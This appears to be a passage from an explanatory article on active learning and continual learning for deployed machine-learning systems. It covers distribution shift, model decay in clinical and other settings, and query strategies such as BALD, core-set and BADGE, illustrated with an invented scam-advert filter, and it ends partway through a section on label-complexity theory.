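# Active Learning and Lifelong Learning in Deployed AI Systems

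## Why do learning systems need new data after release?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn skills from examples instead of hand-written rules. Active learning and lifelong learning are two of its subfields. In active learning, the program chooses the examples that people label with correct answers. Lifelong learning, often called continual learning, means updating a program on a sequence of new data while keeping the abilities it already has. Both matter for systems already in use, because correct answers cost money and the world keeps changing after the developer finishes training.

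### Basic terms and an invented example

A model is a computer program that turns an input, such as the text of an advert, into an output, such as the probability that the advert is a scam. Most current models are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes training as repeatedly adjusting these weights. When the model gets an example wrong, an algorithm changes the weights slightly to reduce the error, and this process repeats over a very large number of examples.

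For many tasks, each training example needs a label, which is the correct answer attached to it. An annotator, usually a person but sometimes another model, supplies the label. The unlabelled examples form the pool. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specific set of data. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. Deployment is when a developer puts the finished system to its intended use, either inside the company or with outside customers.

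Suppose a company that sells advertising space runs a filter for scam adverts, and the scammers keep changing their methods. A million adverts reach the filter each week, and these form the pool. The company can afford to have its annotators, who are fraud specialists, label 500 of them as "scam" or "honest", which is one advert in 2,000.

### What a label costs

Expert time is expensive, which can justify a budget as small as 500. Mercor, an American company that supplies experts to AI laboratories, said its specialists earned an average of $111 an hour, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* in September 2026. In January, Mercor had given the average as $86 on its website (Fortune, 2026). Simple tasks pay $12 to $25 an hour, while recruiters have advertised $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an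 Hour to Train Models*.

These wages are for AI-training work of all kinds, including writing hard problems for models, so they are not a price per label, but they allow a rough estimate. If a specialist paid $111 an hour needs five minutes to judge an advert, 500 labels take about 42 hours and cost roughly $4,600. Labelling the full million each week would take some 83,000 hours and cost over $9 million.

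Using cheaper annotators is one solution, but it lowers the quality of the labels. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe a real system similar to the invented filter, which Google uses to find adverts that break its policies. They measured agreement between annotators on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Google's experts agreed with one another at 0.81 on an easier task and 0.78 on a harder one, while crowd workers agreed with the experts at only 0.59 and 0.41.

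The adverts a company wants to catch are also rare. In Google's traffic, fewer than 1% of adverts are clickbait. If one advert in a hundred is a scam, a random sample of 500 contains about five scams, and the company spends nearly all its review money on honest adverts. Avoiding that waste is the main reason to use the model to help choose which adverts the experts review.

### How a trained model goes out of date

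The company could perhaps accept this if it needed the labels only once. It needs them again because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it now receives. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) describes the three standard forms of shift. Here X is the input, Y is the correct answer, and P(Y | X) is the probability of an answer given the input, which the filter is meant to estimate.

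In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the rule linking input to answer, P(Y | X), stays the same. For example, scammers who used to advertise fake lottery prizes might switch to fake investment funds. A fraud specialist would recognise both as scams, but a filter trained on the older kind would have seen hardly any examples of the newer one. Holzinger and Colletti tested something similar with 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013. They trained models to tell male from female portraits using pictures up to a given year, then tested them on later years, when hairstyles, clothing and image quality had changed. Accuracy fell by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The networks with the highest accuracy on their own period, about 93%, lost the most. This is not a pure example of covariate shift, because a haircut that marked one sex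 in 1950 need not do so in 1975. Holzinger and Colletti interpret the losses as a mixture of changed inputs and a changed rule.

The frequencies of the classes, P(Y), can also change, which researchers call label shift. *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* reports that insurers denied 44.8% of claims in the first month of the test period but 33.0% over the full twelve months. One of the model's scores, which depends on how common denials are, dropped from 0.881 to 0.777. The model's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is unaffected by how common denials are, dropped by only 0.035. The paper therefore attributes part of the apparent decline to the changed frequency of denials and not to the model. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5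 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A change in frequency can still cause serious errors. Suppose a certain phrase is 50 times as common in scams as in honest adverts. If scams rise from 1% to 3% of all adverts, the chance that an advert with that phrase is a scam rises from 34% to 61%. The wording and ranking of the adverts stay the same, but a filter that still estimates the risk at 34% will let through adverts it should stop.

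Finally, the rule linking inputs to answers can change, so that the correct answer for the same input changes too. This is called concept drift, a change in P(Y | X). Krause and Chang note that Google's safety policies evolve, and an advert that was acceptable under last year's policy may break this year's. Concept drift is the most expensive form of drift for anyone who has paid for labels, because it makes some of the old labels wrong, whereas a change in the inputs alone leaves them correct and only requires additional ones. Krause and Chang write that in the worst case, the developer has to retrain on an entirely new data set.

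### How fast models decay in use

Most measurements of decay come from benchmark data, not from products. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) instead followed four AI systems in routine clinical use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody altered the models, their inputs or their alarm thresholds in that time, so any change in performance came from the conditions around them.

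| System | AUROC before release | AUROC, first 6 months | AUROC afterwards | Calibration slope before release | Calibration slope after 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration of ward patients | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| C: support for diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| D: bad outcomes, from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

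All four systems got worse at ranking patients, with AUROC falling by between 0.02 and 0.07. The calibration columns are arguably more worrying. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of the patients assigned a 20% risk fall ill. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the predicted risks are too extreme. In systems A and B, the slope had already fallen to 0.88 and 0.86 during the first six months, when the AUROC had barely moved. A hospital that watched only the AUROC would have noticed the problem late, even though alarms depend on the absolute risk.

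The likely causes were missing inputs and late-arriving data, which tracked the decline in calibration much more closely than changes in patient demographics did, although Kopanitsa treats these as associations, not proven causes. Confirmed diagnoses, which served as the labels for system C, also took two to eight weeks to arrive, and the hospital could not check the model's recent work before then. The table does not establish a general rate of decay, because it covers only four systems at one organisation and AUROC measures ranking, not the share of correct decisions.

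Other measurements suggest that models do not get worse at one general rate. In *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026), a classifier for questions on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, fell in 52 weeks from an AUROC of about 0.76 to below 0.45, worse than random guessing. Retraining it every quarter recovered much of the loss. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a model trained on data from 2008 still scored 0.85 on Hong Kong patients from 2018, compared with 0.88 for training data from either 2013 or 2017. Presumably the signs that a patient is dying change more slowly than the habits of forum users. Scam advert detectors probably get worse at a rate closer to the forum classifier's, because scammers actively look for gaps in them.

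Retraining more often does not always help. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* replayed emergency visits from 2018 to 2023. A model that was never retrained averaged 0.875, compared with 0.893 for half-yearly retraining and 0.892 for quarterly retraining. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) reports that in fraud detection, retrained models stayed ahead of one that was never retrained, but each of them also declined, so retraining would need to be repeated to maintain performance.

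*Temporal Generalization* (2025) reports that even very large models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, do worse on data from after their training period, and argues that retraining such models frequently costs too much to be practical. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Active learning, continual learning and their neighbours

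Each week, the company with the scam filter must therefore choose which 500 adverts the specialists should see, and active learning is the study of that choice. The company must then update the filter with the specialists' answers without making it worse at what it already does well. This is the subject of continual learning, and it is difficult because a neural network trained only on new data can abruptly lose earlier abilities, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

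Online learning and transfer learning are easy to confuse with continual learning. Online learning means updating a model after each example or small batch as the data arrive. It usually aims to do well on the data that come next, so an online learner may discard old abilities it no longer needs, whereas a continual learner has to keep them. Transfer learning means using what a model has learned on one task to help it learn another. Fine-tuning a general language model into a scam filter is transfer learning, but it is not continual learning if the model is allowed to get worse at other tasks, such as writing poetry.

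Retraining from scratch avoids the problem of forgetting because the developer discards the old weights and trains a new model on the old and new data together. Bengio and colleagues describe developers who instead keep large models current by continual fine-tuning and by connecting them to databases of recent facts, without repeating the main training run. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* therefore overstates the case when it says developers must retrain a large language model from scratch to update it, like a driver who can learn to park only by repeating the whole driving course.

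### Where a change can be stored

Connecting a model to a database changes what the system does without changing the model's weights. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026) distinguish three places where a system can change.

New information lasts the shortest time in the current conversation. If the scam filter runs on a language model, an employee can paste in descriptions of three new scams, and the model will use them to judge the next adverts in that session. The effect ends with the session. An external memory lasts longer. The company stores the same descriptions outside the model, and the system looks them up in later sessions. Chatbots that recall a user's earlier chats generally work this way. Transformer explains that Claude, Anthropic's model, keeps such information in a separate database and consults it as needed. The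 company can also change the model's weights by fine-tuning the filter on its 500 labels. That change persists without any lookup, and it may affect verdicts on adverts unrelated to those labels.

Pacchiardi and colleagues express this as a formula. After turn t of session s, the system is in a state z, which includes the conversation so far, any stored memories and the weights. Its output for an input x comes from a probability distribution p(· | z, x). In a frozen system, z never changes, so the distribution depends only on x. If the conversation, memories or weights can change, the same advert can get different verdicts on Monday and Friday.

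Their definition of "continual learning" is wider than the older one because it covers conversations and external memories as well as weights. But for general-purpose systems it includes only changes that the system makes automatically as it gains experience, which excludes one-off fine-tuning by a user and new versions that a developer releases. A company whose engineers update the filter's weights every month, while preserving its earlier skills, practises continual learning in the older sense but not in theirs. The difference matters for testing because engineers who release a new version have one new version to test. When each customer's copy adapts to that customer, the copies become different from one another, and possibly nobody has tested any of them in its present state.

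## How does an active learner choose which examples to have labelled?

An active learner scores unlabelled examples by how useful their labels are likely to be, then sends the highest-scoring ones to annotators. Researchers call this selection rule a query strategy. Strategies differ mainly in how they estimate usefulness: by the model's uncertainty about an example, disagreement between several models, how much a label would change the model, or how well the chosen examples cover the unlabelled pool.

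### The pool-based loop

Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, describes the usual arrangement as a cycle that starts with a few labelled examples and a large pool. For the scam filter, it would run like this:

1. The company trains the filter on the adverts that already have labels.
2. The filter scores all million adverts in the pool.
3. The query strategy selects 500 of them.
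4. The fraud specialists label those 500, and the company adds them to the labelled set.
5. The company retrains the filter on the larger set and goes back to step 2.
6. The company stops when the money runs out or when more labels no longer help.

The first round needs labelled examples that the model did not choose. In *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019) began with 100 examples picked at random. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) built OpenAI's filter for hateful, violent and sexual text. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, they tested their active learning loop starting with 6,000 public examples. In each of three rounds, the model scored 500,000 pieces of real traffic, and the researchers picked about 2,000 for labelling.

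Retraining often starts from fresh weights. Ash and colleagues did this in every round, and *BatchBALD* (Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal, 2019) found that it helped the model improve even when each round added very few labels.

Rules for when to stop labelling vary more. In Google's advert system, Krause and Chang stop when the model agrees with the experts as closely as the experts agree with one another, or when the model's agreement with the experts stops rising. In their experiments, it stopped rising first, after five or six rounds. A company facing scammers can't really finish labelling, because next week's pool of examples will be different.

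In stream-based active learning, one of the two main variants, examples arrive one at a time and the learner decides immediately whether to ask for a label, usually by comparing a score with a threshold. This suits devices with too little memory to hold and rank a whole pool of examples. It also suits simulations. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin, 2026) describes simulations of moving atoms that pause whenever the model's uncertainty about the forces gets too high. A slow quantum-mechanical calculation then supplies the label, the model is updated, and the simulation continues.

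In query synthesis, the learner generates its own examples for labelling. Settles recounts a 1992 attempt to train a network on handwritten characters this way, but many of the generated images were hybrids that no human annotator could recognise. The method works better when an experiment supplies the label. A "robot scientist" designed and ran tests of whether yeast mutants would grow in various chemical mixtures, at a hundredth of the cost of randomly chosen experiments.

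### Three measures of doubt

The simplest strategy is uncertainty sampling, which picks the examples whose labels the model predicts with the least confidence. There are three common ways to measure uncertainty. In the table, p₁ is the model's probability for the most likely class, p₂ is its probability for the second most likely, and the sum runs over all the classes. Suppose the filter sorts adverts into "honest", "scam" and "breaks another rule", and has to choose which of two adverts to have labelled, given the probabilities shown.

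| Measure | Rule | Advert A: (0.45, 0.44, 0.11) | Advert B: (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least confidence | lowest p₁ | 0.45 | 0.50 | A |
| Margin | lowest p₁ − p₂ | 0.01 | 0.25 | A |
| Entropy | highest −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ | 1.39 bits | 1.50 bits | B |

Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over all the classes. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Advert B has higher entropy because its second and third most likely classes both have a real chance of being right, whereas advert A's third class is unlikely. The margin compares only the two most likely classes. If the company only cares about the final verdict, A is probably the better advert to have labelled, since a tiny change in the model's weights would reverse the verdict on it.

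With only two classes the three measures always agree, and they all pick the advert whose scam probability is closest to 0.5.

### Doubt that a label can remove

The filter may give an advert a score of 0.5 because its training data contained nothing similar, in which case a label would be informative. It may also give that score when the training data contained hundreds of similar adverts, half of them scams, because the wording alone doesn't distinguish the scams from the rest. One more label would then change very little. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic, which more data can reduce, and the second aleatoric, which is noise in the answers themselves. The noise depends on what information the model has. A specialist who looks up the advertiser's company registration might be able to classify an advert that can't be classified from its text.

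Query by committee is an early method for finding reducible uncertainty. The developer trains several models on the same labelled data, varying their random starting weights or the subset of data each one sees, and asks for labels where the models disagree. If they all fit the known labels but differ on a new advert, labelling that advert will provide evidence against some of them. Settles reports good results with committees of only two or three models, while Chepkasov and colleagues give three to eight as typical in their field. The computation needed for training rises in proportion to the number of models.

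One measure of disagreement is vote entropy, which is the entropy formula applied to the share of votes for each class. It's crude, because models at 0.51 and 0.49 vote against each other while models at 0.51 and 0.99 vote the same way. A finer measure uses the full probabilities. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, proposed a score known as BALD, for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement:

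BALD(x) = H[y | x] − E_θ( H[y | x, θ] )

Here H is entropy, θ is one possible setting of the model's weights, and E_θ is the average over all the settings that are plausible given the labelled data. The first term is the uncertainty of the averaged prediction, and the second is the average uncertainty of the individual models.

Suppose two equally plausible models both give an advert a 0.5 chance of being a scam. Their averaged prediction is also 0.5. It has an entropy of 1 bit, as does each model's own prediction, so BALD is 1 − 1 = 0. For a second advert, one model gives 0.9 and the other 0.1. The average is still 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each model's own prediction has an entropy of only about 0.47 bits, so BALD is about 0.53 bits. Uncertainty sampling on the averaged prediction would rank the two adverts equally, but BALD picks the second because its label would help show which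 model is right.

This is the standard way of splitting uncertainty in two. Total entropy equals the average entropy of the individual models (the aleatoric part) plus the BALD score (the epistemic part), as *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) sets out. The second advert's 1 bit of total entropy is therefore 0.47 bits of noise and 0.53 bits of reducible uncertainty.

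BALD also saves computation. Its value is how much the label should, on average, reduce uncertainty about the weights. Calculating this directly would require updating the model for every candidate and every possible answer, which is two million updates for the advert pool. Houlsby and colleagues showed that the formula above gives the same number from the current models' predictions alone. For neural networks, developers often obtain the varied models with little computation by using dropout, which switches off random units each time the network makes a prediction.

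In practice, the two estimates are much less separate than the formula suggests. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites a benchmark on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, in which the estimates had a rank correlation of at least 0.88 across a range of methods, so images that scored high on one mostly scored high on the other. In a separate comparison, the correlation was 0.985 for a pretrained network and 0.312 for one trained from scratch. This is a problem for a company that plans to fine-tune a pretrained model.

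BALD can still be useful for ranking examples, even if it measures reducible uncertainty badly. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) found that it chose better training data than plain entropy did, although entropy tended to be the better estimate of how much uncertainty the model would eventually lose. A more serious concern is that the models in a committee may agree and be wrong. In their review of more than seventy studies, Chepkasov and colleagues report that disagreement tracked true error only weakly and unreliably in several recent comparisons, and that uncertainty estimates are often least reliable where they matter most. This may be because models trained on the same labels share the same gaps.

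### Estimating the effect of a label before buying it

A company wants its filter to make fewer errors, so a strategy can try to predict those errors directly instead of relying on the filter's uncertainty. *Toward Optimal Active Learning through Sampling Estimation of Error Reduction* (Roy and McCallum, 2001) proposed testing each possible label before requesting the real one. For every candidate advert, the procedure adds it to the training set labelled "scam", retrains the filter, and estimates the new filter's error over the rest of the pool. It repeats this with the label "honest", then averages the two estimates, weighted by the probability the current filter assigns to each label. The specialists then label the advert that gives the lowest expected error.

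With a million adverts and two possible labels each, this method would require retraining the filter two million times. Each retrained filter would have to score about a million adverts, so choosing one advert would take about two trillion predictions. Roy and McCallum made the method workable for text by using naive Bayes, a simple classifier based on word counts, where adding an example changes only a few of the counts. They also suggested testing a random subset of candidates and estimating the error on a few hundred examples. With 1,000 candidates and 300 test adverts, choosing an advert takes 2,000 retrainings and 600,000 predictions. Retraining a large neural network 2,000 times for each label is still impractical.

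The method also has to estimate error without knowing the true answers, so it uses the current filter's probabilities in their place. It therefore favours examples whose labels would make the filter more confident in its current predictions. Roy and McCallum acknowledge that this seems counter-intuitive, but argue that the most informative labels are usually consistent with the learner's existing predictions for most of the pool. That's a reasonable assumption for sorting documents into stable topics, but it seems less safe against scammers who are trying to exploit the filter's errors.

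Expected model change is a cheaper approach, which asks how far a label would move the weights. It measures this by the gradient, the list of numbers that sets how far training on an example adjusts each weight. A long gradient means a large change. Because the label is unknown, the strategy computes the gradient for each possible label and averages their lengths:

score(x) = Σ_y P(y | x) · ‖gradient of the loss on (x, y)‖

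This needs two gradients per advert and no retraining. In logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features, the score is 2p(1 − p) times the length (norm) of the feature vector x, where p is the probability of "scam". The first factor is largest at p = 0.5, so the strategy resembles uncertainty sampling. The second factor makes it also favour inputs with unusually large feature values, whether or not they resemble anything else in the pool.

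Settles warns that uncertainty sampling, query by committee and expected model change can all waste labels on outliers, such as an advert made up of garbled symbols. The model may be very unsure about this advert, but no other advert looks like it, so labelling it doesn't help the model classify the others. A simple correction Settles describes is to multiply each example's score by its average similarity to the rest of the pool.

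BALD has this problem too, and a bigger pool makes it worse. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which only predictions for inputs between 0 and 1 matter. Labelling points ever further from that interval can provide unlimited information about the model but almost none about those predictions. Large pools contain more of these remote points, and BALD selects them. In the paper's experiments, BALD's accuracy fell as the pool grew.

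Their alternative, EPIG (expected predictive information gain), measures how much a label should reduce uncertainty about the answer for another input x′, drawn at random from those the model will actually face:

EPIG(x) = E( H[y′ | x′] − H[y′ | x′, x, y] )

For classification, maximising EPIG is equivalent to minimising the expected error after the label arrives, if error is measured by log loss, which most classifiers train on. This is close to Roy and McCallum's aim, but EPIG is estimated from the joint predictions of several sampled models, which avoids retraining for each candidate. The company still has to specify which adverts it cares about, and the obvious choice, last month's traffic, would not include next month's scams.

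### Why a batch needs variety

The scores so far rate one example at a time, but the company needs 500 examples. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, say deep networks need labels in batches because one label has no reliable effect on a large network and retraining after each label would take too long. Specialists also can't wait for a new model after labelling each advert.

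Choosing the 500 adverts with the highest scores can waste labels on near-duplicates, because near-identical adverts get near-identical scores and so rank high together. The two models from earlier gave an advert scores of 0.9 and 0.1. Ten copies of that advert have a total BALD score of 5.3 bits, but labelling them all can provide at most 1 bit of information about which of the two equally plausible models is right. Two copies together provide only 0.74 bits, although their separate scores add up to 1.06.

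Kirsch and colleagues tripled the training set of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with slightly noisy copies and selected ten images at a time. Picking the images with the top BALD scores did worse than picking at random. Their method, BatchBALD, scores the batch as a whole, so overlapping information counts only once. It builds the batch one example at a time, adding whichever most increases the joint score, and this always reaches at least 63% of the best possible score for the batch. Calculating the joint score exactly requires considering every combination of labels, and ten two-class examples already have 1,024 combinations. They computed it exactly for roughly the first four images and then estimated it by random sampling.

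Sener and Savarese drop uncertainty altogether. Their core-set method picks examples so that every other example in the pool lies close to a labelled one. With d for distance, it chooses the batch that minimises the largest gap:

max over i of ( min over labelled j of d(xᵢ, xⱼ) )

Sener and Savarese measure the distance between examples using the network's representations of them in its second-to-last layer. A greedy version of their method keeps adding the example furthest from everything already labelled. They prove that the difference between the average error on the labelled examples and on the whole pool is limited by the largest distance from any example to its nearest labelled one, plus a term that shrinks as the pool grows. A label that doesn't reduce this distance doesn't improve the guarantee. The proof assumes that the model makes no errors on its labelled examples and that similar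 inputs tend to have similar labels. Careful scammers try to break the second assumption by making scams resemble legitimate inputs.

BADGE, the method of Ash and colleagues, combines doubt with variety. It gives each example a gradient for the final layer, computed as if the model's favourite label were correct. For class i, this gradient is

(pᵢ − 1[i is the favourite]) · z(x)

where z(x) is the network's internal representation and the bracketed indicator is 1 for the favourite class and 0 otherwise. The length of the gradient reflects doubt. For adverts with representations of the same size, one that the filter puts at 50–50 has a gradient 50 times as long as one it is 99% sure about. The direction reflects what kind of advert it is.

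BADGE then draws the batch at random, one example at a time, with a probability proportional to the squared distance between the example's gradient and the nearest gradient already chosen. An example with a long gradient pointing in a new direction is likely to be drawn, while a near-copy of a chosen advert is unlikely to be. Most of the adverts the filter is sure about are also unlikely to be drawn, because their gradients are all near zero and therefore close together.

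### What two strategies would miss in the scam filter

Suppose this week's million adverts include 3,000 near-copies of a fake investment offer, and the filter gives each a scam probability between 0.49 and 0.51. Another 2,000 adverts are for a new scam, in which criminals copy the text of real flat rentals and collect deposits for flats they don't own. The filter has never had a labelled example of this scam, and it gives each of these adverts a scam probability of 0.01.

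Uncertainty sampling would probably use all 500 labels on the investment offer, though a few dozen might have been enough. It would select none of the rental scam adverts, because a score of 0.01 ranks them behind everything the filter is less certain about. Next week the filter would no longer be uncertain about the investment offers, but it would still give the rental adverts 0.01. A committee wouldn't necessarily help, because if every member learned from the same old labels and also gives 0.01, the BALD score is zero.

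Core-set selection would handle the investment offer well, since one or two labelled copies would cover the rest of the 3,000. It could also find a new scam that looks unlike anything labelled so far, even if the filter was sure about it. The rental scam would probably still escape, because it copies honest adverts and may sit right beside labelled honest ones in the network's representation. The network learned that representation from older scams, so it may not capture the detail that distinguishes this one from an honest advert. Most of the labels would also go to unusual but honest adverts, because 99% of the pool is honest.

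BADGE is particularly weak here because of how it estimates an example's influence. It uses the gradient for the favourite label, which Ash and colleagues prove is never longer than the gradient for the true one, and they present this as a cautious estimate. For the rental advert, the estimate is far too low. If a specialist labelled the advert "scam", the true gradient would be 99 times as long as the one BADGE used. BADGE would therefore rarely select the advert for labelling, even though the filter would learn a great deal from the label.

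The simplest protection is to choose some adverts at random. If the company set aside 100 of its 500 labels for this, it would have an 18% chance of catching at least one rental scam in a given week, and about an 86% chance over ten weeks if the scam stayed equally common. Markov and colleagues at OpenAI combine random selection with two other methods. One picks text that already scores high for some kind of harm, and the other picks text with scores near 0.5. In their trial, about 40% of the chosen samples were undesired content, compared with 3.4% of a purely random selection. Only the random part reliably reaches text that the model wrongly scores as safe.

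Information about advertisers can also help select adverts for review. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (2024) describes a Google system that finds candidate adverts partly by their similarity to known violations and partly by similarity between advertisers. It then removes duplicates and samples from clusters. Comparing advertisers might catch a known fraudster who switched to rental scams, but both methods could miss a new fraudster with a new scam.

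The more recent Google process that Krause and Chang describe concentrates on the border between the classes. A language model first labels every advert "clickbait" or "benign", and the system clusters each class separately. Where clusters from the two classes overlap, it sends experts the closest pairs of adverts with opposite labels. These adverts are uncertain cases, and they are varied because they come from many parts of the border. But an advert that the model labels benign, deep inside a benign cluster, would never form such a pair. Krause and Chang also use about half of the expert labels, chosen at random, to measure the model's agreement with the experts. The test therefore misses the same adverts as the training data, and agreement could reach the stopping point while a new scam kept running.

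## How many labels can active learning save in theory?

Most of the query strategies above don't guarantee how many labels they will save. Learning theorists try to provide such guarantees by working out how many labels a learner needs to bring its error below a chosen level. The saving can be very large or zero, depending mostly on how rare the positive examples are and how reliable the labels are.

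### Binary search for a threshold

Suppose the scam filter uses a single number, the annual return that an investment advert promises. All adverts that promise more than some unknown figure are scams, the rest are honest, and the specialists never mislabel an advert. The company wants a threshold that misclassifies at most 1% of adverts, so the allowed error, ε, is 0.01.

If the company labels adverts at random, it learns only that the true threshold lies between the highest return among the honest adverts and the lowest among the scams. Narrowing that gap to about 1% of all adverts takes on the order of 100 labels. An active learner can instead sort 100 unlabelled adverts by promised return and ask whether the middle one is a scam. If it is, so is everything above it, and the upper half needs no more labels. Each further label halves what remains, so about 7 labels are enough (2⁷ = 128).

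Random labelling generally needs a number of labels proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error, while binary search needs about log₂(1/ε). Cutting the allowed error tenfold therefore takes ten times as many labels with random labelling, but only three or four more with binary search. In *Two faces of active learning*, Dasgupta points out that binary search needs about 20 labels where random labelling needs a million. A simulated example in MIT's lecture notes *Growing or Compressing Datasets* took about 6 active queries, compared with nearly 100 random ones.

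### Why rare positives remove the saving

Binary search works because one label settles the labels of many other adverts. Suppose instead that the filter looks at the rent in adverts for flats, and the scams are all the adverts in one interval of rents, low enough to attract victims but not so low that they look suspicious. If this interval holds 1% of the adverts, an "honest" label reveals almost nothing about where the interval is. Random queries take 100 tries on average to find the first scam, with a 37% chance of finding none in the first 100. Sorting the adverts by rent and checking evenly spaced ones is guaranteed to find a scam, but can also take about 100 queries.

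After the first hit, binary search can find both ends of the interval with few labels. To reach an error of 0.1%, the evenly spaced search and the two binary searches would together take about 110 labels, compared with roughly 1,000 if the examples were chosen at random. For an error of 1%, active learning saves nothing, and labels are hardly worth collecting, because a filter that passes every advert is already wrong only 1% of the time.

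The same problem affects linear separators, which divide examples with a straight line or, when there are more features, a flat surface. Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* considers data spread around a circle, where a straight line cuts off an arc. If the arc could be any of 100 separate slices, each holding 1% of the data, a query tests only one slice, and the learner has to check about half of them to have an even chance of finding the right one. If the line splits the data evenly, a few random labels will find an example of each class, and two binary searches then locate the ends of the arc. The growth in the number of labels therefore ranges from log(1/ε) to 1/ε, depending on the line. The best-known positive result assumes that the data is spread evenly over the surface of a sphere and that the separator passes through the centre. It avoids the problem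 because such a separator always puts half the data on each side.

*On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) restates a general test that Hanneke and Yang proved in 2015. When labels are free of noise, a learner that queries a pool can get down to log(1/ε) labels on every data distribution only if the star number is finite. The star number is the size of the largest set of examples where some classifier has, for each example, a rival that disagrees with it on that example and no other in the set. If that classifier is the correct one, each query can rule out only one rival. Thresholds have a star number of 2, but the star number is infinite for intervals and two-dimensional separators.

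If the learner can invent its own examples, two-dimensional separators need only about log(1/ε) labels, but this doesn't help with intervals. Label noise removes part of the benefit. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) shows that for separators on bell-curve data with noisy labels, even a learner that invents its own examples needs at least about 1/p or 1/ε labels, whichever is smaller, where p is the share of the rarer class. For a scam that makes up 1% of adverts, 1/p is again 100.

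### The region of disagreement

The reasoning behind binary search also applies to classifiers with many features, though the method itself has no obvious equivalent there. The learner keeps every candidate classifier that fits the labels so far. The region of disagreement is the set of examples on which at least two of these candidates predict different labels. Outside this region, all the candidates predict the same label, so the learner can infer it without requesting it.

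The simplest method, which Cohn, Atlas and Ladner proposed, takes examples as they arrive and requests a label whenever one falls inside the region. Although it doesn't look for the most informative example, with a threshold in the middle of the data it would request about 9 of the first 100 labels on average, only two more than binary search.

Both methods fail badly if a label is wrong. Suppose the true threshold has a quarter of the adverts below it, and a specialist mislabels the middle advert as honest. Binary search then discards the half that contains the answer and ends up just above the middle, misclassifying about 25% of adverts. Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006), in *Agnostic Active Learning*, introduced A², the first algorithm with guarantees under any kind of label noise. It drops a candidate only when there is enough statistical evidence against it:

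1. A² draws random examples from the region of disagreement and buys their labels.
2. From these labels it calculates a lower and an upper limit for each candidate's error in that region.
3. It discards every candidate whose lower limit is above the smallest upper limit, since some other candidate is almost certainly better.
4. If the survivors still disagree on more than half of the old region, A² buys more labels. Otherwise it moves to the smaller region and starts again.
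5. It stops when the remaining uncertainty about the error, multiplied by the region's share of all the data, is at most ε.

Each round at least halves the region, so reaching an ε of 0.01 takes about seven rounds. Balcan and colleagues also prove that A² never needs many more labels than random labelling.

The number of labels per round depends on how quickly the region shrinks as the candidates improve. Hanneke, in *A Bound on the Label Complexity of Agnostic Active Learning*, gave the first general limit on how many labels A² requests. The analysis rests on the disagreement coefficient, θ. To calculate it, take all the classifiers that differ from the best one on at most a share r of the data, measure the share of the data on which any of them disagree, and divide by r. θ is the largest value this ratio can reach:

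θ = sup over r > 0 of ( P(region of disagreement at distance r) / r )

For thresholds, θ is 2. The thresholds within 1% of the best one can lie on either side of it, so together they disagree on 2% of the data. For the interval of rental scams, θ is at least 100. At a distance just over 1%, the candidates include tiny intervals anywhere on the line, so the region of disagreement is the whole data set. Dividing that region's share of the data, 1, by the distance, 0.01, gives 100.

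With perfect labels, the simple method needs at most about θ · d · log(1/ε) labels, ignoring smaller factors. Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of classifiers is. It is the size of the largest set of examples that the class can label in every possible way, so it is 1 for thresholds and 2 for intervals.

These guarantees are hard to use with a neural network. Tracking every candidate is usually impossible, and Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008) note in *Importance Weighted Active Learning* that the statistical limits are often so loose that the learner requests far more labels than it needs. A large network can also fit almost any labelling of a small training set, so its candidates would presumably disagree nearly everywhere and the region of disagreement would hardly shrink.

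### What noisy labels cost

Real labels are noisy. Google's advert experts, for instance, often disagreed with one another. Let ν be the error of the best classifier in the class, whether the cause is mistaken labels or a class too simple for the problem. The learner now aims for an error of at most ν + ε. Ignoring constants, the part of the label count that comes from noise is:

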